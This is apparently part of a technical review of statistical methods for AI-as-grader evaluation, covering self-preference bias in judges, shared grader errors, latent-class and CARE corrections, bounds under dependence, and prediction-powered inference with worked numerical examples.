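Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders also favor similar systems when they judge written answers. Nine graders marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Goel and colleagues measured similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions, as

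similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Observed agreement takes account of the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

The scores graders gave to systems had an average correlation of 0.84 with the systems' similarity to the grader. Better models tend to be more similar to a capable grader, so Goel and colleagues controlled for the systems' multiple-choice accuracy, which left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

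The control is imperfect because multiple-choice accuracy is a noisy measure of how good a model's written answers are, which is the problem Brunner and Austin described.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing graders on the same systems. Graders from four model families chose between responses from every pair of those families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. No grader judged its own responses. The simplest measure of bias, how much more a grader supports its own family than the others, mostly reflects quality, since its correlation with the families' strength was 0.95. It made Qwen, the strongest family, look heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, look neutral.

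Awuni and colleagues instead asked whether a model family's responses get more support from that family's own grader than from the other three. All four families' responses did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Yi's, for example, got 49.7 percent support from the Yi grader and 42.1 percent from the others. Controlling for human verdicts did not shrink the effect, though the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. Graders predicted their own family's text better, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 percent.

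In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of generated text and found that, under blind conditions, the models did not favor their own. If graders' self-preference comes from familiar wording, it should disappear in a task without generated text. Labeling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. An evaluator can remove such labels more easily than the style of generated text.

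### How a wrong reference creates correlation

Most of these studies count an error whenever a grader disagrees with the reference label. If the label is wrong, every grader that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item, so the errors of independent graders can look correlated. The size of this effect follows from the model of label errors in the earlier sections, but nobody measured it in these datasets.

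Take two possible answers, graders who are wrong 20 percent of the time, and a reference that is wrong on 10 percent of items, with all errors independent. A grader departs from the reference when exactly one of them is wrong, on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent of items. Two graders both depart from it in two cases:

- The reference is right and both graders are wrong, on 0.9 × 0.2² = 3.6 percent of items.
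- The reference is wrong and both graders are right, on 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4 percent of items.

In total, two graders' errors coincide on 10 percent of items, whereas unrelated errors would coincide on 0.26² = 6.76 percent. The difference, 0.0324, is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance, 0.26 × 0.74, gives an apparent correlation of 0.17. At that correlation, nine fully independent graders would appear to be worth only 3.8 independent graders.

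In general, if a is the graders' error rate and e the reference's, and the reference's errors are unrelated to the graders',

apparent covariance = true covariance + e(1 − e)(1 − 2a)².

Reference errors matter more as graders improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors. The table gives the results for nine independent graders.

| Graders wrong | Reference wrong | Apparent correlation | Apparent effective number |
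|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.17 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 2% | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.45 | 2.0 |

The last row is close to Kohli's result for RewardBench.

The gap between predicted and actual panel accuracy has the same weakness. In the worked example, each grader appears to be right 74 percent of the time, and nine independent graders with that accuracy should reach 94 percent by majority vote. They would score 88 percent against the reference, because the majority is nearly always right and the reference is wrong more often. An analyst would find a gap of 6 points and blame it on shared errors, even though the graders' errors are independent.

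Wrong answer keys also make better models' errors look more similar. Suppose questions have four options, 5 percent of the keys are wrong, and models' mistakes are independent and evenly spread across the wrong options. When two models are both marked wrong, they give the same answer 37 percent of the time if each is truly 60 percent accurate, and 78 percent of the time if each is 90 percent accurate. Much of this apparent shared error comes from both models giving the right answer when the key is wrong. The Hugging Face questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark in which Land and Bikel found faulty keys.

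The measure from Goel and colleagues has the same flaw, since a wrong key lowers measured accuracy and with it the agreement expected by chance. For two independent models on ten-option questions with 5 percent wrong keys, the measure would be 0.29 if both are 90 percent accurate but only 0.03 if both are 50 percent accurate. The two systems in their Qwen example scored 41 and 51 percent, so the flaw probably mattered little for models like those, though it would matter much more for today's models.

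### Which cause explains Kohli's results

The reference for MNLI, the majority of 100 labels per item, is open to doubt. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected those labels for MNLI and SNLI items chosen because only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected the two rounds of judgments that Chew and colleagues analyzed, on 500 MNLI items. On 37.6 percent of the items, the second round exposed at least one label that the annotator who gave it no longer defended. Those errors are in the new labels and are not direct evidence about the majority of 100. But an average of 1.5 different labels per item survived the annotators' review of their own labels, so many items may have more than one defensible answer. If nine models all choose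 a defensible answer that differs from the reference, they are counted as sharing an error.

Reference errors alone still don't explain Kohli's numbers. Suppose that, with three possible answers, the reference is wrong on 20 percent of items and the graders are each wrong on 18 percent, independently of one another. This would reproduce both the average grader's 67.5 percent accuracy on MNLI and the correlation of 0.39. But the panel would then score about 80 percent rather than the observed 72, and all nine graders would disagree with the reference on about 86 items rather than the observed 51.

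The scores of the best single graders are further evidence of shared errors. If graders' errors were independent, the panel's majority vote would nearly always be right, and its score would be close to the share of reference labels that are correct. A single grader can't score above that share unless it repeats some of the reference's mistakes. Yet the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI, 2.5 on AlphaNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench. So either the graders share mistakes with each other, or the best ones share mistakes with the reference. Mistakes shared among the graders seem more likely to explain most of the gap, but the true effective number of graders could be well above 2.

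Kohli checked whether ambiguous items were responsible by looking only at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80 percent of people agreed. The effective number rose only to 2.67. This is limited evidence against ambiguity as the explanation, because graders presumably make few mistakes on such items, so a few wrong labels are enough to produce a high correlation.

To separate the two causes, the evaluator needs trusted labels on a random sample of items. Experts should assign these labels without seeing the graders' answers. The evaluator then recalculates the graders' errors against the trusted labels, and any correlation that remains is real. The evaluator can record the results as in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where expert reviewers classified each apparent error as a mistake by the model, a mistake by the grader, or a defect in the question or its reference solution.

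Checking only the items that every model fails takes less work but overstates how often labels are wrong, because wrong labels are more common among those items. All twelve models in the medical study missed 107 of 3,076 questions. A model-based audit confirmed doubts about the answer keys for 65 of these (61 percent) and for none of 60 questions that all twelve had answered correctly. Guo found the same percentage among photographs that 66 classifiers got wrong. But the model used in the medical audit may make the same mistakes as the twelve.

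Agreement among the models can't replace the experts. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 questions about images, and on 134 of them all usable answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key. The keys might be wrong, or the models might share errors. When two of the models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent when the questions were shuffled. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspicious questions, which found independent support for a wrong label in only one.

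Trusted labels can also reveal errors that the graders share with the reference, which all of these correlations miss. When they all make the same mistake, no error is counted, so the measured correlation can be lower than the true one.

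## Correcting for shared errors without trusted labels

When an evaluator has several graders but no trusted labels, any correction depends on an assumption about how the graders' errors are related. The usual assumption, conditional independence, can fail badly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) reports the labels that three AI graders gave to 1,000 responses, 65 percent of which experts judged toxic. The middle column below shows the results of applying the latent class formulas for independent graders to those labels, without using the experts' judgments.

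| | Estimate assuming independence | Result from expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses | 51% | 65% |
| Toxic responses caught by GPT-4 | 97% | 80% |
| Toxic responses caught by GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 66% |
| Toxic responses caught by Claude-2 | 43% | 35% |

The first estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance does not explain the gap. All three graders missed the same 14.2 percent of the toxic responses, whereas independent graders with the same accuracy would have jointly missed only 4.5 percent. The formulas treat most of these responses as harmless, so they overestimate how well the graders catch toxic ones.

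### Independence among similar items

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use a weaker assumption. They require three or more graders whose errors are independent among items with the same true label and observed features. These features can include length, language or a text embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's content and style).

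Suppose two graders are each wrong about 5 percent of short answers and 30 percent of long ones, and half the answers are long. Even if their errors are independent among answers of the same length, the errors have a correlation of 0.11 across all the answers, because both graders do worse on long ones.

The latent class model therefore works within each group, as long as the analyst assumes that a chosen grader does better than chance. When the features are embeddings, almost no two answers have identical features, so Egami and Shin model each error rate as a function of the features.

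They aim to run regressions on AI-generated labels. An evaluator could estimate the difference in accuracy between systems by regressing an answer's correctness on the system that wrote it. The system would then be one of the features, so the method would allow for graders that are more lenient toward one system than another.

#### The debiased estimator

Once the analyst has the error rates, each label can be replaced by a number that is right on average:

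corrected label = (label − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to a single item. If a grader accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, an acceptance becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29. Neither value makes sense for one answer, but they average 1 over the right answers and 0 over the wrong ones.

The error rates are only estimates, however, and mistakes in them carry over into the corrected labels. Egami and Shin reduce this problem by combining the corrected labels of three graders, M₁, M₂ and M₃, into

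M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

If each corrected label averages 1 over the right answers, and the graders' errors are independent, every product also averages 1 and the combination averages 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose mistakes in the error rates raise each average to 1.1. The combination then averages 3 × 1.21 − 2 × 1.331 = 0.968, so it is off by 0.032 instead of 0.1. If only one grader's error rates are wrong, the combination still averages 1.

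Egami and Shin also divide the items into parts and correct each part with error rates estimated from the others. They prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples, even if the modeled error rates become accurate fairly slowly as data are added.

Adding a poor grader can make the estimate less precise. For right answers, the corrected labels of the grader above have a variance of 0.18. A grader that accepts 55 percent of right answers and 45 percent of wrong ones has corrected labels with a variance of about 25, because the formula divides by the difference between those two rates, which is only 0.10.

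#### Results when the assumption holds

Egami and Shin compared 12,973 political advertisements on Facebook and television in a simulation in which the independence assumption holds by design. The label records whether an ad promotes a candidate, and the true regression coefficient for Facebook is 1.314. The table gives results from 500 simulations.

| Labels used | Bias | Root mean squared error | 95% intervals containing the true value |
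|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 3 graders | 0.186 | 0.191 | 2% |
| Egami and Shin's method, 3 graders | 0.002 | 0.063 | 95% |
| Majority vote of 15 graders | 0.085 | 0.096 | 54% |
| Egami and Shin's method, 15 graders | 0.002 | 0.047 | 95% |

The root mean squared error would be 0.045 with the true labels, so the correction loses little precision when it uses 15 graders. Most of the improvement comes from the first seven graders, because Egami and Shin added the best ones first.

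#### Results when it may not hold

They then tried the method on real AI labels, where nothing guarantees independence. The data are 1,412 online complaints from a study of whether Chinese officials hide accusations of wrongdoing from their superiors. GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4 labeled whether each complaint accused prefecture-level officials. The regression estimates how much such an accusation lowers the odds that officials report the complaint upward.

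| Labels used | Reduction in the odds | 95% intervals containing the expert-label result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for all complaints | 65% | |
| One AI grader, treated as correct | 32% to 85%, depending on the grader | 15% to 57% |
| Egami and Shin's method, no expert labels | 57% | 86% |
| A correction using 500 expert labels | 72% | 98% |

The intervals come from 500 resamples of the complaints. Egami and Shin's method does far better than relying on any one grader, but its intervals miss the expert-label result 14 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as they should.

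The choice of graders may be partly responsible. The method needs at least three groups of models, and Egami and Shin recommend treating models from one family as a single group, within which errors can be related in any way. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4 are from the same family, so there are only two groups here. Using more families might not be enough, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share errors even across developers.

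The expert labels may also contain errors. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) points out that noise in human labels attenuates the coefficients that researchers use as benchmarks. If that happened here, the true reduction is larger than 65 percent, and the estimate of 57 percent is further off than it appears.

### Hidden common causes

The cause of a shared error may not be among the observed features. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat such causes as hidden. In their model, graders' scores depend on the true quality of a response and on one or more hidden confounders, such as a preference for long answers. A few graders may also have direct links to each other. For numerical scores, the procedure has four steps:

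1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the graders' scores. Its entries reflect how closely two graders' scores are related after allowing for all the other graders.
2. Split this matrix into a part with few nonzero entries, which represents the direct links, and a part that a small number of hidden factors can explain.
3. Take the factor behind the most shared variation to be quality, and the others to be confounders.
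4. Combine the graders' scores, giving more weight to those that reflect the quality factor more strongly.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, CARE uses the direct links to sort graders into three groups that are independent given quality and the confounder. It then fits something like a latent class model with four hidden categories, one for each combination of quality (good or bad) and confounder (present or absent).

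The third step replaces trusted labels. If the graders respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE's quality scores will measure length instead. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest either identifying the quality factor from a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the graders most evenly.

For numerical scores, the proof that CARE can separate the factors also assumes that the factors affect the graders in unrelated patterns. If higher quality raises every grader's score, a confounder must raise some graders' scores and lower others'. The proof still holds under small departures from this assumption, but a preference for long answers shared by all the graders is a large departure. In the earlier example where quality and a shared error affected every grader equally, CARE would merge the two into one factor and weight the graders equally, as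 a plain average does.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small language models as graders. On all six datasets with numerical scores, it had a lower error than every alternative. The largest improvement over majority voting was 27 percent, on UltraFeedback. But a plain average also did better than majority voting there, and CARE's error was only 9 percent lower than that of the plain average.

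On the six datasets with verdicts or preferences, the three-group version beat majority voting on all six and all the other existing methods on five. The version for numerical scores did worse than majority voting on three. On one of those three, it was right 54 percent of the time, while majority voting was right 63 percent of the time and the three-group version 70 percent. An evaluator without trusted labels could not check from the data at hand which version was more accurate.

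In another test, the graders judged empty answers designed to fool them, such as the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted 44 to 67 percent of these, depending on the type. CARE accepted none for two of the six types but 37 to 50 percent for the other four.

### Links between particular graders

Dawid and Skene's model can also be extended to allow for dependence between graders. According to Egami and Shin, Bouyamourn and Spirling's manuscript *Interpretable Aggregation of Correlated LLM Annotations* (2026) does this and works out when analysts can combine correlated labels. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan take a similar approach in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). Ising models can give each pair of graders its own tendency to agree beyond what the true label explains.

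Links between graders' errors can change the inferred label even when the analyst knows every grader's accuracy. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common, that two graders are each 80 percent accurate, and that a third is 90 percent accurate. The first two accept an answer and the third rejects it. If the graders err independently, the odds that the answer is right are 4 × 4 / 9, a probability of 64 percent. If the second grader always copies the first, its vote adds no information, so the odds fall to 4/9, a probability of 31 percent, and the inferred label changes from right to wrong.

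The analyst has to estimate the links between graders' errors along with everything else. Walter and Irwig count 9 unknowns and 15 observed shares for four independent graders. Adding one link for each of the six pairs raises the unknowns to 15, which leaves no spare data to test the model. If the links differ between right and wrong answers, there are 21 unknowns, more than the observed shares can determine. The analyst therefore has to restrict the links, and Albert and Dodd showed that the wrong restriction can bias the results.

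### What the tests can detect

With three graders, estimating the latent class model takes all the observed shares, so Egami and Shin could not have tested independence this way in their study of Chinese complaints. Four graders leave 6 spare shares and five leave 20. Egami and Shin propose two tests that use them. One compares how often each combination of verdicts occurs with how often the fitted model predicts it. The other repeats the estimate with different subsets of at least three graders, which should all give the same result apart from sampling error.

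Suppose a system is right 60 percent of the time, and each of four graders accepts 90 percent of its right answers. Its wrong answers include ordinary ones (30 percent of all answers), which each grader accepts 10 percent of the time, and persuasive ones (10 percent of all answers). A grader that falls for persuasive answers accepts them as often as right ones, and any other grader treats them as ordinary wrong answers. Apart from this, the graders' errors are independent. With unlimited data, each set of three graders would give these estimates of the system's accuracy:

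| Who falls for persuasive answers | Graders 1, 2, 3 | Graders 1, 2, 4 | Graders 1, 3, 4 | Graders 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders 1 and 2 | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| All four | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The estimates in the first row conflict, so the independence assumption must be false. But the evaluator cannot tell from the test which estimate to believe. If the disputed answers were right and graders 3 and 4 wrongly rejected them, the verdicts would be the same and the true accuracy would be 70 percent.

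In the second row, all the estimates agree but are wrong. The graders appear to accept 10 percent of wrong answers and actually accept 30 percent. Their verdicts have the same distribution as those of four independent graders judging a system that is right 70 percent of the time, so no test can detect the problem, however many answers or similar graders the evaluator adds.

A weaker shared error can leave evidence. If every grader accepted persuasive answers half the time, a large enough sample of verdicts would reveal a third category of answers, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether those answers were right.

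Observed features help if they capture the cause of the shared error. In the earlier example, the graders judged claims by plausibility, so their verdicts on equally plausible claims would be unrelated to the truth and to each other. An evaluator who conditioned on plausibility would see the graders' agreement disappear, a clear warning that it did not reflect the truth. If the features captured plausibility only partly, some agreement would remain, and the method would wrongly count it as evidence of the truth.

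Egami and Shin also suggest measuring an item's difficulty by how much additional graders disagree about it. This helps with items that confuse graders in different ways, but if an answer fools all of them, they agree and the item looks easy.

### Bounds that allow any dependence

Chen and colleagues make no assumption about how the graders' errors are related, and accept a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. They show that if nothing is known about the graders' accuracy either, the range is always 0 to 100 percent, since the graders might agree only because they all respond to something unrelated to the truth. Assuming that right answers get at least as many acceptances as wrong ones doesn't narrow the range, because the numbers could be equal.

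To get a narrower range, the evaluator needs minimum values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, taken from an earlier validation study or other outside evidence. The method therefore still relies on trusted labels, although they need not be for the items being evaluated.

Suppose a grader accepts 70 percent of a system's answers. If it accepts at least 90 percent of right answers, then 0.9 times the share of right answers cannot exceed 70 percent, so at most 77.8 percent are right. If it rejects at least 90 percent of wrong answers, then 0.9 times the share of wrong answers cannot exceed the 30 percent that it rejected, so at most 33.3 percent are wrong and at least 66.7 percent are right. In general,

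(accepted share + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ true accuracy ≤ accepted share / minimum sensitivity.

The range widens as the evaluator assumes less:

| Assumed sensitivity and specificity | System's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both exactly 90% | 75% |
| Both at least 90% | 67% to 78% |
| Both at least 80% | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| Both at least 70% | 57% to 100% |
| No minimum | 0% to 100% |

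If the evaluator knows exactly how often the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, only one true accuracy is consistent with the grader accepting 70 percent of answers. If the evaluator knows only that both rates are at least 90 percent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 67 to 78 percent. It is 67 percent if the grader accepts every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones, and 78 percent if it rejects every wrong answer and 10 percent of right ones. Lower minimums widen this range.

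Each additional grader gives its own range, and the true value must lie in all of them. For the toxicity data, Chen and colleagues used the sensitivity and specificity measured against the expert labels as minimums. GPT-4's labels put the toxic share between 49.7 and 70.7 percent. The other two graders' ranges contained GPT-4's, so adding them did not narrow it. Using the full pattern of agreement did not narrow it either. Allowing for sampling error in the minimums widened the range to 46.8–74.4 percent.

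The ranges had to contain the experts' 65 percent because the minimums came from the same 1,000 responses. They also contain 51 percent, the estimate obtained by assuming independence, so checking that estimate against the ranges would not have revealed that the assumption was wrong.

Evaluators can narrow the range by storing each grader's verdict separately. If Chen and colleagues had kept only the number of graders that flagged each response, the range would have widened to 34.8 to 73.1 percent, because a flag from Claude-2 would have counted as much as one from GPT-4. They had only these counts for another 28,194 responses, and the range for those was 55.4 to 100 percent.

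The distribution of scores can also narrow the range for the true share of positives. Chen and colleagues simulated one model answering five versions of each question, where 65 percent of items were truly positive and sensitivity and specificity each averaged at least 70 percent. The average score alone gave a range of 38.3 to 81.2 percent. For the true share to be as low as 38.3 percent, every positive item would need five positive answers, but only 20.7 percent of items had five. Using the whole distribution ruled out such cases and narrowed the range to between 47.9 and 78.4 percent.

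If two graders' ranges do not overlap, at least one of the assumed minimums is wrong. But the ranges can also overlap when a minimum is wrong. In the earlier example where persuasive answers fool all four graders, each grader accepts 66 percent of the system's answers. Suppose the evaluator takes minimums of 90 percent from a validation study that contained no persuasive answers. Every grader's range is then 62 to 73 percent, which excludes the true accuracy of 60 percent. The graders' actual specificity on these answers is 70 percent, and using that as the minimum specificity gives a correct range of 51 to 73 percent. To learn that specificity has fallen, the evaluator needs trusted labels for some of the new answers.

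## Correcting with a small set of trusted labels

If experts check a random sample of a system's answers, the evaluator can estimate how often the grader and the system err together instead of making assumptions about it.

In the earlier squared-error example, a system had an observed error of 0.50 against noisy labels, the label noise had a variance of 0.30, and the covariance between the two errors was 0.05. For each item in the trusted sample, the evaluator can subtract the system's squared error against the trusted label from its squared error against the ordinary label. These differences average 0.30 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.20. Subtracting 0.20 from 0.50 gives the true error of 0.30, without separate estimates of the noise or the covariance. The same calculation corrects the ranking that shared errors reversed in the other example. The corrections are 0.14 for system A and 0.30 for system B,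 which reduce their errors to 0.25 and 0.20 and correctly rank B ahead.

The cost depends on what the experts label. If they work out the correct answer to each question, the same trusted sample can be used for every system that answers those questions. If they judge a particular system's answers, each new system needs a new sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. It makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the cheap labels. To estimate a system's accuracy, the evaluator takes four steps:

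1. Have the grader judge all the answers.
2. Have experts judge a random sample of them.
3. On that sample, calculate how much the grader's acceptance rate exceeds the experts'. This is the grader's average error.
4. Subtract it from the grader's acceptance rate on the remaining answers.

Suppose a system has answered 10,400 questions and experts check 400 of the answers, with these results:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
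|---|---|---|
| Experts say right | 270 | 14 |
| Experts say wrong | 40 | 76 |

The grader accepts 77.5 percent of the sample and the experts accept 71.0 percent, so the grader's average error is 6.5 points. If the grader accepts 76.0 percent of the other 10,000 answers, the estimated accuracy is 76.0 − 6.5 = 69.5 percent.

The variance of this estimate has two parts, one for each average:

variance = (variance of the grader's verdicts) / 10,000 + (variance of the grader's errors) / 400.

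The first part is 0.76 × 0.24 / 10,000 = 0.000018. For the second, the grader's error is +1 on 40 answers, −1 on 14 and zero on the rest, which gives a variance of 54/400 − 0.065² = 0.131. Dividing by 400 gives 0.000327. The total is 0.000345, and its square root is a standard error of 1.9 points. The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 71.0 percent with a standard error of 2.3 points. Matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 600 expert labels.

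Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 trusted labels. The standard error would be 1.8 points even with unlimited grader verdicts.

With a poor grader, the method can do worse than the trusted labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore let the data decide how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = experts' acceptance rate + λ × (grader's rate on unchecked answers − grader's rate on checked answers).

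Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value here is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 70.0 percent with a standard error of 1.7 points, about as precise as an estimate from 690 trusted labels alone. In large samples, the estimate with the best λ is never less precise than one from the same trusted labels without the grader. With few labels, choosing λ from the same data adds some error.

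The grader must not have been trained or tuned on the trusted sample, because the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for inference (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). If an evaluator rewrites the grader's prompt until the grader agrees with the experts on those 400 answers, its average error will be smaller on them than on the other answers, and the evaluator will subtract too little.

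### Checking some answers more often than others

Experts' time may be better spent checking the answers that the grader is likely to misjudge. Design-based supervised learning, introduced by Naoki Egami and colleagues in 2023, allows this as long as the evaluator sets and records each item's chance of being checked. According to Egami and Shin, neither this method nor prediction-powered inference requires assumptions about the AI's errors.

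In its simplest form, the method replaces the grader's label on each checked item with

grader's label + (trusted label − grader's label) / chance of being checked,

and leaves the other labels alone. An item with a 2 percent chance of being checked stands in for 50 items, so its correction counts 50 times. If every item has the same chance, the average of these labels is the prediction-powered estimate. The method was designed for regressions, so an evaluator can also use the corrected labels to study how accuracy varies with, say, question length.

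Leaving out the weights can badly distort the estimate of the grader's error. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers are long, and the grader's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points too high on long answers and 2 points too high on short ones. Experts check 200 long answers and 180 short ones. The grader's average error over all the answers is 3.8 points, but the unweighted average over the checked answers is 11.5.

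*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that goes to posts that break its rules. Each day, Pinterest draws a weighted sample that favors widely seen and risky posts, and an AI model labels them. Pinterest measures the model's error rates on posts sampled the same way, because a validation set chosen for convenience would give inaccurate rates. Violations are rare, so even a low false alarm rate matters. If 0.1 percent of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of what it flags is a false alarm.

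### Correcting through sensitivity and specificity

Trusted labels can also supply the two error rates that the Rogan–Gladen correction needs. In the example above, the grader accepts 95.1 percent of right answers and 34.5 percent of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is (0.760 − 0.345) / (0.951 − 0.345) = 68.5 percent. Its standard error is 2.8 points, which is larger than that of an estimate from the trusted labels alone. The correction uses the trusted sample only to estimate the error rates and ignores the experts' finding that 71 percent of the answers in it were right. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples when the trusted items are a random sample of the items being evaluated.

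Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction and give a formula for confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both error rates. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 trusted ones, their 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the grader's raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracy levels.

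Lee and colleagues then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a random tenth of the votes as trusted labels, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and the corrected estimate was no more precise than one from the human votes alone for any of the seven graders they examined on this benchmark.

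By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers cannot improve on the trusted labels for any system if its accuracy is below 85.4 percent. At 90 percent, it helps only with systems that are between 17 and 83 percent accurate.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, ran the same comparison with newer models. Eight models judged each other's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, which gave 56 pairs of system and grader. The correction would need fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers for only 6 of those pairs. The best case was GPT-5.5 grading the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where 100 labels with the correction were as useful as 145 without it. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, the correction did not save labels for any pair.

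A grader's overall accuracy poorly predicted its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84 percent of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but correcting those verdicts would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5 percent of the questions correctly, so a grader that accepted nearly every answer would still be right most of the time. These results count against the Rogan–Gladen correction, not AI graders in general, because PPI++ would give such a grader little weight instead of amplifying its errors.

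### When an error rate does not carry over

The main argument for the Rogan–Gladen correction is that the grader error rates it uses may still hold when the evaluator reuses old trusted labels. Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the grader's average error, which depends on how many answers are right. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the grader accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The share of answers it accepts is therefore 20 percentage points too high for a system that is right 25 percent of the time, 10 points too high at 50 percent, and correct at 75 percent.

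If the evaluator measures the average error on one of the other two systems and applies it to the one that is right half the time, the estimate will be 40 or 60 percent, depending on which one was measured. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 50 percent in both cases, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all three systems.

That advantage disappears if the grader misses one system's mistakes more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two MMLU-Pro subjects. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the grader, and 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

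| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Grader's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both systems | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate trusted labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

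In biology, correcting with shared error rates made a wrong result much worse. When two systems share error rates, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For any grader that does better than chance, this divisor is positive and less than one, so the correction can enlarge a difference but never change its sign. In biology, the divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33.

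PPI++ picked the right winner in biology, but its interval missed the true difference. When the grader is this weak, the method relies almost entirely on the trusted labels, so an unlucky sample of questions could explain the miss.

Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each system and reporting how far they differ. A large difference is good evidence against using one set of rates for all systems, but sharing rates can still mislead when the difference is small. In math the difference was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction put Qwen 9 points ahead in what was practically a tie. The check also requires trusted labels for every system, so sharing saves less labeling than it was supposed to. When the grader separates right from wrong answers poorly, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for a method that gives a better-looking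 estimate.

### Why a grader saves at most half the labels

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

The proof has three parts. First, with unlimited grader verdicts, the best-weighted prediction-powered estimate has 1 − ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the trusted labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the trusted labels. This means n trusted labels combined with the verdicts give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) trusted labels alone. Second, no other unbiased method can achieve a lower variance without modeling the individual items. Third, ρ² cannot exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the system.

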